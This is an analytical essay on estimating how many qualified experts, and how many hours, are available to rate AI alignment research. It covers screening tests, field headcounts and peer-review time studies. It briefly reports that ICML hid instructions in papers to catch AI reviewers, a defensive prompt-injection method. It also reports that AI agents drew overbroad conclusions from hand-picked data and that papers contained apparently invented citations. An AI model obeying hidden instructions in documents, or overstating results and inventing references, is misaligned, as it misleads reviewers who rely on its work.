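The calculation uses only the judge's own scores, so it needs no ground truth. It assumes that an expert must at least be able to tell items apart, and must do so in roughly the same way on another day. Taking the ratio prevents a judge from doing well by meeting only one of these requirements. For example, a rater who gives every proposal a 3 is perfectly consistent but doesn't distinguish between proposals at all.

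A rater can be consistent and discriminating and still be wrong. If a third rater reversed A's scores, giving 5 where A gave 1 and 4 where A gave 2, that rater's index would also be 20. More realistically, a rater who always preferred the longer proposal would get a similarly high index. A low index is therefore a good reason to drop an applicant, but a high one shows only that the applicant applies some stable standard.

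The index can also penalise raters for improving their ratings. Cooper's ratings moved closer to the Redwood panel's final average when she rechecked them, but the formula would count those changes as inconsistency. Raters may also remember their first scores and repeat them, which would make them look more consistent than they are. Leaving a few weeks between readings and hiding the repeats among new items both help. At TASTE's reading speed, scoring ten proposals twice takes two hours per applicant.

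### A screening test with 25 gold pairs

To find out whether an applicant's standard is a good one, the team has to compare the applicant's choices with labels it trusts. Suppose it has a gold set of 25 pairs and asks applicants to pick the better proposal in each. If an applicant matches each gold label with probability p, independently across pairs, the chance of matching at least 17 is:

P(pass) = sum for k = 17 to 25 of C(25, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(25 − k)

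Here C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose which k pairs the applicant gets right. An applicant who guesses (p = 0.5) passes 5% of the time. One who matches the gold labels 77% of the time, the estimated rate for researchers on TASTE's benchmark, passes 90% of the time.

Most applicants will fall between these two, so the table also includes a middling rater who matches 60% of the labels. The last two columns assume 100 applicants, of whom 40 are good raters, 40 are middling and 20 are guessing.

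| Pass mark | Guesser passes | Middling rater passes | Good rater passes | Number who pass | Share of them who are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 21% | 59% | 98% | 67 | 59% |
| 16 | 11% | 42% | 96% | 58 | 66% |
| 17 | 5% | 27% | 90% | 48 | 75% |
| 18 | 2% | 15% | 80% | 39 | 83% |
| 19 | 1% | 7% | 65% | 29 | 89% |

Raising the pass mark from 17 to 19 shrinks the panel from 48 people to 29, and ten of the 19 people excluded are good raters. The average panel member would then match 75% of gold labels instead of 73%. That's a bad trade if expert hours are scarce. Going from no test to a pass mark of 17 is much more worthwhile, because it raises the average from 65% to 73%.

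The 90% figure is probably a little optimistic, because the TASTE raters had discussed the proposals and an applicant would take the test alone. If good raters working alone match only 70% of the labels, about a third of them will fail a test with a pass mark of 17. A longer test reduces both kinds of error. With 50 pairs and a pass mark of 35, roughly 90% of raters who match 77% of the labels still pass, but only about 10% of middling raters do.

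The makeup of the panel also depends heavily on who takes the test. Suppose an open call brings in 1,000 applicants, of whom 20 are good raters and the rest can only guess. With a pass mark of 17, 18 good raters and 53 guessers pass. Three-quarters of the panel would then be guessing, even though almost every guesser fails the test. This is the best argument for credentials, publication rules and nominations. They are weak at ranking researchers, but with little effort they can remove most of the people who have no relevant knowledge before anybody spends hours on testing.

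Retakes make it easier to pass by guessing. A guesser who gets four attempts, each with fresh pairs, has about a 20% chance of passing at least once. Using fresh pairs each time also requires making four times as many.

Applicants' time may well be the test's largest cost. Rating fifty proposals at six minutes each takes five hours, so 100 applicants would spend 500 hours, which is $50,000 at $100 an hour. In the example above, that is more than ten hours of testing for each person who passes. The TASTE raters worked only about nine hours each, so a test like this would have used more expert time than the ratings did. Such a test makes sense for raters who will each work a hundred hours or more.

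A team could test candidates without paying them, as Stelmakh and colleagues did. But that study offered students recognition from a leading conference, and 28% of those who received a paper still never sent in a review. Senior researchers would probably be less willing to spend five unpaid hours proving that they are qualified.

### Making the gold set

The labels in a gold set should come from people who know the topic, but it is not obvious how well they need to know it. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik et al., 2026) compares two levels of familiarity. Five hired annotators with graduate degrees judged long AI-written answers to research questions, mostly in computer science. In the near-expert condition, they chose existing questions within or near their own areas. In the deep-expert condition, they wrote questions about topics they knew intimately, usually from their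 own research, and judged the answers.

An AI judge's overall scores matched the near-experts' preferences on 65% of pairs and the deep experts' preferences on 57%. When Hwang and colleagues showed annotators cases where the AI judge had disagreed with them about whether a passage was relevant, near-experts switched to the judge's answer more often than deep experts, who were more inclined to call the disagreement a matter of opinion. Hwang and colleagues conclude that AI judges can imitate a general researcher better than a specialist.

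These figures come from 60 pairs in one condition and 75 in the other, so an eight-point gap could easily be due to chance. The two conditions also used different questions. The effect was reversed for relevance, where the deep experts agreed with the AI judge more often (55% against 43%). The study measured agreement with an AI judge rather than accuracy, so it cannot show that the specialists were right. Still, planners have reason to worry that testing raters against a gold set labelled by generalists, or by an AI model, will reject some of the best specialists.

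The ALMA results seem to conflict with this. Reviewers there who said they knew little about a topic received about the same quality ratings as those working in their own field. But those ratings reflect how good a review seemed, and a well-informed generalist can write a helpful review and still prefer the wrong proposal. Letting raters decline items is an easy precaution. NeurIPS (2026) tells its reviewers to inform their area chair right away if they do not feel qualified to judge a paper.

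The cost of the gold set depends mostly on how often the labellers agree. In TASTE, each usable pair of proposals on the same question took nearly five rater-hours. At that rate, 25 pairs would take 118 rater-hours, or about $11,800 at $100 an hour, and a separate set of 25 for each of TASTE's three research areas would take about 355 hours. Pairing proposals from different questions would reduce the time for 25 pairs to between 25 and 43 hours, but applicants would face easier and less realistic choices.

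Hwang and colleagues' figures suggest a much lower price. They paid annotators $31 an hour on average, and ranking three answers took 45 to 50 minutes. Two annotators agreed on 55% of the resulting pairs (they could also call a tie, so guessing would give less than 50%). A team that kept only the agreed pairs could collect 25 in about 24 hours of annotator time, for roughly $750.

Labels made this way would be much less reliable, though. If two raters each pick the better item 65% of the time and err independently, they will agree on about 55% of pairs (ignoring ties), and more than a fifth of the labels they agree on will be wrong. An applicant with perfect judgment would match only about 78% of such a gold set, and would fail the screening test almost one time in ten.

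## Counting the qualified people

A screening test only covers people who apply, so a plan also needs an estimate of how many qualified raters exist. Nobody keeps a register of alignment researchers, so the practical approach is to start with the number of people in the field and estimate how many have enough experience, know the right subfield and would agree to rate.

### The best public headcount

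*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that 67 organisations had 604 full-time equivalents (FTEs) working on technical AI safety in September 2025. One FTE is one person's full-time work, or the same amount shared among several people. Technical AI safety is somewhat broader than alignment research because it includes work on security and misuse. McAleese estimated that another 500 FTEs worked in policy, governance and advocacy, but most of them would be of little use on a panel judging technical research.

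He found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool. For each one he looked at the team page, LinkedIn, and the authors of its publications, and then made what he calls an intuitive guess. The UK's AI Security Institute has the largest entry, at 50 FTEs. Anthropic has 40, METR (which measures what AI systems can do) has 31, and Google DeepMind has 30. More than half of the entries have five or fewer. The rows add up to 629, and removing three organisations that closed in 2024 leaves 604. (The 645 printed under the table is left over from an earlier version.)

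An exponential curve fitted to McAleese's data grows by 21% a year. That rate is probably too low, because he gave each organisation its current size for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, for instance, is listed with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it opened. This makes the early field look bigger and its growth slower. His count was about 300 in 2022 and doubled over the next three years, which is growth of 26% a year, although part of the rise comes from listing more organisations.

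### People missing from the count

Several commenters on the post thought the total was too low. One was surprised by the small numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. McAleese replied that he had tried to count teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability (the study of how models work internally), judging partly from published research agendas. He accepted that he might be underestimating companies that were growing quickly, and that many other staff might work on safety some of the time. Another commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. The table lists 10 FTEs for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there put the number at about 18.

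One reader raised a different objection, that McAleese's estimates for past years keep going up. In 2022 he estimated that fewer than 50 people had worked on technical safety in 2016, but by 2025 his estimate for that year was more than 100. The reader reasoned that if each new count includes people who had already been in the field for years but were missed before, the true number is probably 50–100% higher than the current count.

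McAleese's reply weakens that argument. In 2022 he had assumed that each organisation started with one FTE and grew steadily to its current size. Dropping this assumption raised the figures for earlier years even where he had found nobody new. But he had also added organisations, which suggests he is still missing some. The 50–100% range is a reader's extrapolation from a pattern with these two causes, so it is useful in a budget only as a rough allowance.

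The 2025 table probably also undercounts because it has no category for independent researchers, academics and people on training programmes who belong to none of the listed organisations. The 2022 total included about 80 such people, but the 2025 table includes only a few named individuals and research groups. McAleese also agreed with one critic that he was counting people at AI safety organisations, which leaves out anyone such as a language-model researcher who spends half the week on alignment.

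A lot of safety research happens outside these organisations. By one automated count, ICLR and ICML accepted 999 AI safety papers in 2026. Of the 954 with full text available, only 150 had a detectable link to a known safety organisation, fellowship or funder. An AI model picked the papers from their titles and abstracts using a broad definition of safety, so many of the authors have probably never thought about how to judge an alignment proposal. But some could certainly do it within their own specialities, and most of them probably don't appear in McAleese's table.

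The table also includes some people who may not do research. It lists 20 FTEs for MATS and 10 for the London Initiative for AI Safety and related programmes, and some of them presumably run the programmes. This makes the total slightly too high as a count of researchers, but the table probably omits more researchers than the number of non-researchers it includes.

### Safety staff at the AI companies

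The companies could settle part of this by publishing the size of their safety teams, but they have declined to. The most recent outside estimate comes from Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic employed 119 of the 373. The count appeared in a Bloomberg column by Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, and the figures here are from Mint's reprint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*

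McAleese's figures for the first three companies add up to 85, and xAI is not in his table. Replacing his 85 with Glass.ai's 373 would raise his total from 604 to 892. But Glass.ai counted generously, including temporary fellows, people who take part in bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), and people who work on security or on protecting users' mental health. Olson says the firm probably missed some staff too. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the figures were too low but didn't offer their own. Anthropic argued that safety work is spread across its main teams.

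Even an accurate count of safety staff would overstate the number of potential raters. MATS interviewed people across the field about hiring in late 2025 and found that the leading AI companies separate safety research from production work. Researchers test new ideas, and production engineers build the successful ones into models without making those models worse at other things. The engineering jobs often go to existing employees who know the company's systems. These engineers may be excellent judges of whether a safeguard will work in a real product, but they may not be able to judge a proposal for studying deception.

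No comparable count of the whole field seems to exist for 2026. Growth of 21% would bring McAleese's count of 604 to about 730 by autumn. If the true figure is 50% higher than that, it is about 1,100, and if it is double, about 1,500.

### New fellows and scarce seniors

Many more people are trying to enter the field than these totals suggest. According to one estimate from April 2026, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish AI safety research programmes during the year. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers (MATS, 2026). It is moving to three fellowships a year, which would mean about 360 fellows a year if each cohort stays the same size. That is at most 18% of the estimated total, so most fellows must come from other programmes.

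The field seems unlikely to have jobs for all of them. *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, found that 80% now work in AI safety. If the same share of everyone finishing in 2026 did so, 1,600 to 2,000 people would join the field in one year. But growth of 21% would add only about 130 FTEs to McAleese's 604, and only about 230 even to a field of 1,100.

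The 80% figure is probably too high for the wider group. The author produced it quickly, without formally defining what counts as working in AI safety, and calls it directional. A third of the alumni came from MATS, one of the most selective programmes. About a fifth had done more than one fellowship, so 2,000 completed fellowships would mean fewer than 2,000 people. Some fellows train in governance or return to a degree.

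In 23 interviews conducted by MATS, mostly about technical work, hiring managers, research leads and funders described a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise others. Each senior person can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops. Organisations therefore hire people who can work almost alone, and they look above all for candidates they or a trusted colleague have worked with directly.

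MATS says the hardest skill to develop is research taste, which it describes as the ability to identify promising directions, scope projects sensibly and set priorities without constant guidance. Rating proposals takes a similar skill. Some interviewees thought that a three-month fellowship was often too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well under close supervision. A completed fellowship is therefore weak evidence that someone can rate proposals.

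MATS acknowledges that these are impressions from interviews. It did not measure how many senior researchers exist. It also trains researchers and raises money to train more, so it has an interest in people believing that talent is scarce. Still, the complaint dates back to at least 2024, when *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, which MATS based on 31 interviews, reported that large AI companies wanted experienced researchers to work through a backlog of experiments.

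Some of the reported shortage may come from cautious hiring. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with organisation leaders and recruiters. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, yet jobs elsewhere stay open for months. One candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. But the professionals interviewed came from fields such as policy, law, government and operations, so faster hiring might bring in good managers without adding many people who can judge technical research.

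There are at least enough willing senior people to run MATS. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports about 120 fellows and 100 mentors in a typical cohort. The mentors give up time to help less experienced researchers, so they would be the obvious people to approach for a rating panel, but time they spend rating may come out of the supervision that employers say is scarce.

### From headcount to rater-hours

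A planner can turn these figures into rater-hours by multiplying the headcount by the share of people who pass each requirement, then by the hours each remaining person would give. The calculation below is for a project in one subfield that requires raters with at least two years in AI safety. It treats each FTE as one person, although the actual number of people is somewhat higher because some researchers work part-time.

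The low headcount estimate of 600 is McAleese's 2025 count, unadjusted. The middle and high estimates of 1,100 and 1,500 raise that count by 50% and 100%, respectively, to correct for people it missed, and add a year's growth. They leave out most of the conference authors who work on safety only occasionally.

**Experience.** There is no public table of how long people have worked in the field, but its growth rate gives an estimate. If the field grows by a fraction g each year and a fraction d of its members leave, then

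share with at least t years = ((1 − d) / (1 + g))^t

The denominator accounts for the field's growth, and the numerator for people who have left. With 21% annual growth, 55% of today's researchers have at least two years' experience if 10% leave each year, and 68% do if nobody leaves. With 26% growth and 20% leaving, the share is 40%. The growth rates come from McAleese's counts, but the departure rates are assumptions. The formula also assumes that newcomers and veterans are equally likely to leave, but newcomers probably leave more often.

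Two years is only an example, and it would exclude an excellent machine-learning researcher who moved into alignment last spring.

**Competence in the subfield.** McAleese counts 122 FTEs at organisations he labels as interpretability (20% of his total), 100 at those he labels as evaluations (17%), and only 11 at those he labels as AI control, one of TASTE's three research areas. The real number for control is higher, because he gives each organisation one label and counts control researchers at a large institute under another.

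Conference papers are just as unevenly spread. The automated count found 2,328 safety papers between 2019 and mid-2026, of which 657 were about interpretability. TASTE's areas had far fewer, with 164 papers about supervising more capable models, nine about control and five about building misaligned models. Researchers publish much of their work in these areas as preprints or blog posts, so counting conference papers overstates the shortage. The counts still suggest that a panel for control will be harder to fill than one for interpretability.

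Working in a subfield doesn't guarantee good judgment, and some people outside it will know enough to rate. A range of 10% to 40%, with a central estimate of 20%, is mostly an assumption.

**Willingness.** TASTE gives no acceptance rate, but the number of MATS mentors suggests a rough upper limit. If the field grows 21% a year and 10% of its people leave each year, about 23% of them have at least five years' experience, or 250 out of 1,100. If all 100 mentors came from this group, 40% of it would be giving time to MATS. The actual share is lower because some mentors are less experienced or work on governance. Mentors also get help with their own research, which raters would not. The table uses 40% as the high value and assumes 25% and 10% for the middle and low values.

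The low value for each rater's weekly hours is about half an hour, based on TASTE's nine hours per rater over four months. The middle and high values, two and five hours, are assumptions.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the field | 600 | 1,100 | 1,500 | Evidence, with a rough correction |
| At least two years' experience | 40% | 55% | 68% | Growth from evidence, departures assumed |
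| Competent in the subfield | 10% | 20% | 40% | Mostly assumed |
| Willing to rate | 10% | 25% | 40% | Assumed, with a weak upper limit from MATS |
| **Qualified and willing people** | **2** | **30** | **163** | Calculated |
| Hours each per week | 0.5 | 2 | 5 | Low value from TASTE, others assumed |
| **Rater-hours per week** | **1** | **61** | **816** | Calculated |

In the middle case, a field of 1,100 people yields 30 raters. Lowering the experience standard to six months in the field, as TASTE did, raises the share of people who meet it from 55% to 86% but adds only 17 raters, for a total of 47.

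Admitting recent fellows who have not yet found jobs in the field could make a bigger difference. Mentors rated about 25–35% of fellows in past MATS cohorts as high quality. If 30% of 2,250 new fellows reached that standard and 20% of those knew the subfield, they would add 135 people. The middle column has 121 experienced people at the same stage, before anyone decides whether to take part. But other programmes may be less selective than MATS, and a mentor's praise for a fellow's work is weak evidence of how well the fellow would rank other people's proposals. A team could give these applicants the same screening test as everyone else.

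The gap between one and 816 rater-hours a week looks too wide to plan with, but it exaggerates the uncertainty. Reaching either end would require every step to come out badly, or every step to come out well. Suppose instead that each range has an 80% chance of containing the true value, and that the errors are independent and roughly symmetric in proportional terms. The squared widths of the ranges then add up on a logarithmic scale:

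ln(combined high / combined low) = √(sum of (ln(high / low))²) = √(0.84 + 0.28 + 1.92 + 1.92 + 5.30) = 3.2

The combined range spans a factor of e^3.2, or about 25. That is a factor of five on either side of the middle value, or roughly 12 to 300 rater-hours a week. The range will be wider if the errors are related. For example, higher pay would probably increase both the number of people who take part and the hours each of them works.

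Hours are the largest source of uncertainty, accounting for about half of the total under the root, while headcount accounts for only 8%. Knowing the exact headcount would reduce the factor of 25 to 22, while knowing the exact hours would reduce it to nine. These shares depend on the ranges in the table, but headcount would have to be far more uncertain than it seems to become the main source of uncertainty. A team would therefore learn more from asking 30 researchers in the subfield how many hours they would work at a stated rate of pay than from counting the field again. People tend to promise more time than they give, so a paid trial of a few weeks would be better still.

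### Checking the count with two lists

A planner can also estimate the size of a group from two incomplete lists of its members. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals they cannot see all at once. Suppose one list has 300 qualified researchers, a second list has 200, and 60 names appear on both:

estimated total = 300 × 200 / 60 = 1,000

The second list works as a sample of the whole group. Of its 200 names, 60 (30%) are also on the first list. If the first list contains the same share of the whole group, its 300 names are 30% of a total of 1,000. The two lists together name 440 different people, so the estimate implies that another 560 are on neither.

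With 60 shared names, chance alone could move the estimate to anywhere between about 800 and 1,200. Errors in matching names can also move it. If the planner misses ten matches because one list gives initials and the other gives full names, the overlap falls to 50 and the estimate rises to 1,200.

The larger problem is that the method assumes appearing on one list does not make a person more likely to appear on the other. In a small research field it usually does, because a well-known researcher is likely to publish at conferences, mentor fellows and be named when colleagues are asked for suggestions. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

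For example, suppose the field really has 1,000 qualified people, of whom 200 are prominent and 800 are not. The first list catches 90% of the prominent people and 15% of the others, which makes 300 names. The second catches 60% and 10%, which makes 200. On average they share 108 prominent people and 12 others:

estimated total = 300 × 200 / 120 = 500

The estimate now misses half the field, although both lists are the same length as before. Estimating the groups separately fixes the problem in this example, giving 180 × 120 / 108 = 200 prominent people and 120 × 80 / 12 = 800 others. This would be harder with real data, because the planner has to decide who counts as prominent, and 12 shared names are too few for a precise estimate.

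The estimate can also be much too high if the two lists cover different groups. For example, a list of company staff and a list of university researchers would share few names even if each were nearly complete. The best pair would draw on the same population in unrelated ways, such as a list of people who have published relevant papers and a list of people who attended a broad workshop.

The method is most useful for a single subfield, where it can replace the first three steps of the table. Two researchers at different institutions could each list everyone they would trust to judge a control proposal. If one lists 30 people, the other lists 20, and 15 names are on both lists, the estimate is 40. Both researchers will tend to name the same well-known people, so the true number is probably higher. The team still has to find out how many of these people would agree to be raters.

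## Estimating the hours each piece of research takes

Once a team knows how many rater-hours it can get, it has to estimate how many artifacts those hours will cover. The middle estimate of 61 rater-hours a week would cover about 600 short proposals at TASTE's solo reading speed, or about 15 full papers at four hours each. Most of the evidence on reading times comes from peer review.

### Journal reviews

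Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021), in *A billion-dollar donation*, estimated how long researchers worldwide spent reviewing for journals in 2020. Nobody counts the reviews, so they worked backwards from the 4,701,988 articles that one large database lists for that year. They assumed that journals eventually accept 55% of the papers they send to reviewers, which implies another 3,847,081 papers that reviewers read and journals rejected. They also assumed that each paper gets two reviews, and that accepted papers get one more in a second round:

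4,701,988 × 3 + 3,847,081 × 2 = about 21.8 million reviews

At six hours each, this comes to about 131 million hours. Aczel and colleagues convert this to almost 15,000 years by counting 24 hours of work a day. At the 1,767 hours a year they give for a US worker, the total is about 74,000 years of full-time work.

They attributed 3,636,031 of the reviews to the US, based on its share of published articles. To price an hour, they averaged the salaries of a postdoc ($65,000) and a full professor ($179,736) and divided by 1,767:

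3,636,031 reviews × 6 hours × $69.25 = about $1.5 billion

The six-hour figure is an assumption based on three older surveys, which gave averages of 8.5 hours (2008) and 6 hours (2009) and a median of 5 hours (2016). *The political economy of academic publishing* reports a later survey of Austrian social scientists, which gave an average of 7.35 hours. All these figures are reviewers' own estimates, and Aczel and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate how much they work.

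*Scientific sinkhole* (LeBlanc, Barnes and colleagues, 2023) reports a lower figure from its own survey. The 308 researchers who gave usable answers reported a median of four hours for a first review and two for a re-review. The middle half of first-review answers ranged from three to six hours.

Part of the gap comes from second-round reviews, which Aczel and colleagues also counted at six hours. If their 17.1 million first reviews took four hours each and their 4.7 million re-reviews took two, the total would be 78 million hours instead of 131 million.

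The two studies also use different kinds of average. LeBlanc and colleagues chose medians because their data were skewed by a few very long reviews, which raise the mean but barely affect the median. Total hours equal the number of ratings times the mean time per rating, so a budget has to be based on the mean. Four hours is therefore probably too low for planning, even if it is accurate for a typical review.

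The samples differ too. LeBlanc and colleagues recruited mainly through social media, and 44% of their respondents were in Canada. The survey did not ask about research fields. A theoretical physicist and a nutrition researcher may need very different amounts of time, so neither study can give a reliable figure for alignment research.

The choice of which reviews to count affects the cost at least as much as the hours do. LeBlanc and colleagues put the global cost at $1.1–1.7 billion a year counting only published work, and at $6 billion using Aczel and colleagues' count, which includes rejected papers. The $6 billion figure also uses the older six-hour assumption, and would be about $3.4 billion with the survey's own costs of $179 per first review and $72 per re-review. A rating budget likewise has to cover discarded work, such as TASTE's 24 unused questions.

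Both studies leave out the work of editors, who find reviewers, read their reports and make the decisions. A rating project needs someone to do the equivalent. LeBlanc and colleagues also told respondents not to count time spent on grant proposals, so their figures don't cover proposals, which are mostly what alignment raters have judged so far. On the other hand, journal reviewers spend part of their time writing advice for authors, which a rater who only records a preference can skip.

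### Conference reviews

Machine-learning papers are a closer match for alignment research, but there is less evidence about how long people spend reviewing them. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, estimated the reviewing load for NeurIPS 2026:

30,709 submissions × 3 reviews × 2 hours = about 184,000 hours

They call two hours a working figure for a review done properly, and they did not measure it. If conference reviews took four hours, as the median journal review does, the total would be about 368,000 hours.

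The number of submissions is much better documented and growing fast. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, and the 2026 total was another 42% higher. Arbuzov and colleagues report that ICLR 2027 looks set to exceed 60,000. IntuitionLabs, a vendor that cites the NeurIPS blog, puts the number of reviewers in 2025 at about 20,500. If each paper received three reviews, each reviewer would have written about three, which would take roughly six hours at two hours per review.

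But researchers review for several venues a year. *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed 120 researchers in that field and estimated that each wrote 25 to 32 reviews a year. Of the 14 people who wrote more than 36 conference reviews, 12 had tenure. At two hours per review, 25 to 32 reviews take 50 to 64 hours. Two hours of rating a week would take a similar researcher about 100 hours a year, more than doubling the time they spend evaluating research.

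Reviewers may be putting less effort into each review. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) reports that ICLR papers have received close to four reviews each since 2021. Reviews have become shorter since 2022, and reviewers' average confidence has fallen from 3.77 to 3.62 on a five-point scale. These changes are small, and growing workloads may not have caused them. During the same period, ICLR changed its rules on who must review, and a 2025 experiment gave some reviewers AI feedback on their draft reviews.

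Some reviewers no longer do all the reading themselves. ICML 2026 banned the use of AI in reviewing and hid instructions in the papers it sent out, so that any AI model given a paper would include telltale phrases in its review. This caught about 2% of the authors who had to review, according to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*, which also reports that 21% of reviews at a 2025 AI conference were probably AI-generated. If raters in a rating project also pass artifacts to a chatbot, the team will record very short reading times and pay expert rates for an AI model's judgment.

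### Timed reviews of research ideas

Two linked studies of research ideas in natural language processing (NLP) come closer to what alignment raters do. In the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), 79 researchers reviewed proposals written by people or by an AI system. The human proposals averaged about 900 words and the AI ones nearly 1,200. Reviewers reported spending between five minutes and two hours on each review, with an average of 32 minutes. The reviews averaged about 230 words, and in 80 of the 298, reviewers linked to earlier papers to argue that an idea wasn't new.

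TASTE's raters spent six minutes on 280 words, or about 21 minutes per 1,000 words. The NLP reviewers took about 29 minutes per 1,000. Written comments and searches for prior work could easily explain the difference, so the two figures are fairly consistent.

The second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), recruited 43 researchers, randomly assigned each of them a human or AI idea, and had them run the experiments and write a paper of at least four pages. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the papers and scored the quality of the code, without knowing where the ideas came from. They reported spending an average of 52.5 minutes on each review, with a median of 45, which leaves little time to run the code.

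Reviewers in both studies estimated their own time. They were paid a flat fee per review, so they may have read faster than someone deciding whether to spend a laboratory's money on the project.

### What the hours buy

Half an hour on a proposal doesn't seem to be enough for reviewers to agree. The first NLP study split each idea's reviewers into two groups and checked how often the first group's verdicts matched the second's on ideas the second had placed in the top or bottom quarter. They matched only 56% of the time. By the same measure, reviewers of full papers agreed 66% of the time at NeurIPS 2021 and 72% on language-model papers at ICLR 2024. Full papers take longer to read, but they also contain results, so the extra agreement may have little to do with reading time.

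The second study is a better test because it scored the ideas again after they had been carried out. Beforehand, the AI ideas averaged 5.4 out of 10 overall and the human ideas 4.6. Afterwards, the AI ideas averaged 3.4 and the human ideas 4.0. The final difference is too small to be reliable with 43 projects, but the much larger fall for AI ideas is statistically significant. Si and colleagues also found that an idea's score before execution was mostly a weak guide to its score afterwards.

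The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and newer models may write proposals that hold up better. Still, experienced reviewers found these ideas promising and were wrong about many of them. Finding that out took about 4,400 hours to carry out the 43 ideas and about 160 hours for the 181 reviews of the finished papers.

More reviews per artifact would help to some extent. NeurIPS has twice sent a sample of its papers to two separate committees, in 2014 and 2021. Each time, the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. Arbuzov and colleagues used the 2014 results to estimate how noisy a single review is. If true quality has a variance of 1, they put the variance of one review's error at 2.45. The correlation between the average scores of two separate panels, each with k reviewers, is then:

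correlation = 1 / (1 + 2.45 / k)

This is 0.29 with one reviewer per panel, 0.55 with three, and 0.77 with eight. At two hours per review, those panels take 2, 6 and 16 reviewer-hours per paper.

Arbuzov and colleagues propose having reviewers rank short summaries of every paper, at six minutes each, and fully review only the best 30%. In their simulation, this cuts reviewing time from 6 hours per submission to 3.4 and selects better papers. But the simulation assumes that a six-minute look at a summary is as informative as a full review, which looks optimistic given how little TASTE's raters agreed before discussion. A first pass this quick may still be good enough to remove clearly weak work, since most such work had already been filtered out of the set TASTE's raters disagreed about.

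### Errors planted in manuscripts

Agreement and scores don't show whether reviewers notice mistakes. Medical journals have tested this by deliberately inserting errors into papers. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, sent three test papers, each with nine major errors, to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training made little difference.

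An earlier experiment at the emergency-medicine journal that Callaham and Tercier studied had similar results. For *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues sent the journal's reviewers a fictitious drug trial with ten major errors. The reviewers found about a third of the errors on average, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

Three independent reviewers who each find 29% of the major errors would together find 64% if every error were equally easy to spot. But some errors are much harder to find than others. Suppose half of them have a 50% chance of being noticed by any one reviewer and the other half an 8% chance. The average is still 29%, but three reviewers would together find only about 55%, because they would often notice the same obvious errors. Additional raters are therefore less useful for catching subtle errors than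 the simple calculation suggests. It may be better to give one person several more hours with the code and data.

These were medical papers, and an alignment researcher reading an experiment report might do better or worse. A team running a rating project can find out by planting errors in the reports, such as a wrong baseline or a conclusion that goes beyond the data. If the team gives some raters one hour and others three, it can also measure how many more errors raters find with the extra two hours. Planting errors is one of the few ways to measure the accuracy of ratings on fuzzy work, because the team knows which errors it put in.

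### When the original authors check an agent's work

Expert checking can take far longer than an ordinary review. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be separated, measured and controlled by changing its weights. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data has become unreliable. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model usage, plus computing time for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as a conference submission.

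The authors confidently rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, but they drew broad conclusions from small or hand-picked datasets. A run on the tabular question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had many of the same problems.

Kirgis and colleagues say that grading in this depth takes days, which is one reason they studied only two papers. They don't give the time in hours, and the work may not have filled those days. But the reviewers had already spent months on the same questions, so an outsider would probably need longer to reach the same understanding.

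The months of background clearly mattered. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the tabular paper, recognised that its proposed detector was very close to two published methods. He also noticed that the main text and an appendix described different procedures for the same result. A generalist with two hours could easily have missed both problems. However, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both possible biases.

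AI reviewers had already raised many of the same objections while the agents were working, but mixed them with a lot of minor ones. A team might therefore save time by having a model list possible problems and asking the expert which ones matter. Both papers were bad, though, so the study can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

### Why AI-written work can be slow to check

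Readers usually treat good presentation as a sign of careful work. A person who has run a careless experiment often writes a careless paper, and a reviewer can see this on the first page. A language model can write fluent, well-organised text about an experiment even when the experiment makes no sense, so reviewers have to check things they would otherwise take on trust.

References are one example. Semafor mentions a conference that found hundreds of apparently invented citations in its papers. At three minutes each, confirming that the 36 references in the agent's tabular paper exist and support its claims would take 108 minutes, nearly as long as Arbuzov and colleagues assume for a full conference review. Software can check that a paper exists, but deciding whether it supports the claim often takes some expertise.

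The writing can also be hard to follow even when it isn't obviously bad. Kirgis and colleagues had to ask both agents to rewrite their papers because the first versions were inscrutable. Even then, one reviewer called the prose "dense and heavily hedged", and the other could not quickly tell the important points from the irrelevant engineering details. A reader may have to work through every qualification to find out what the agent did.

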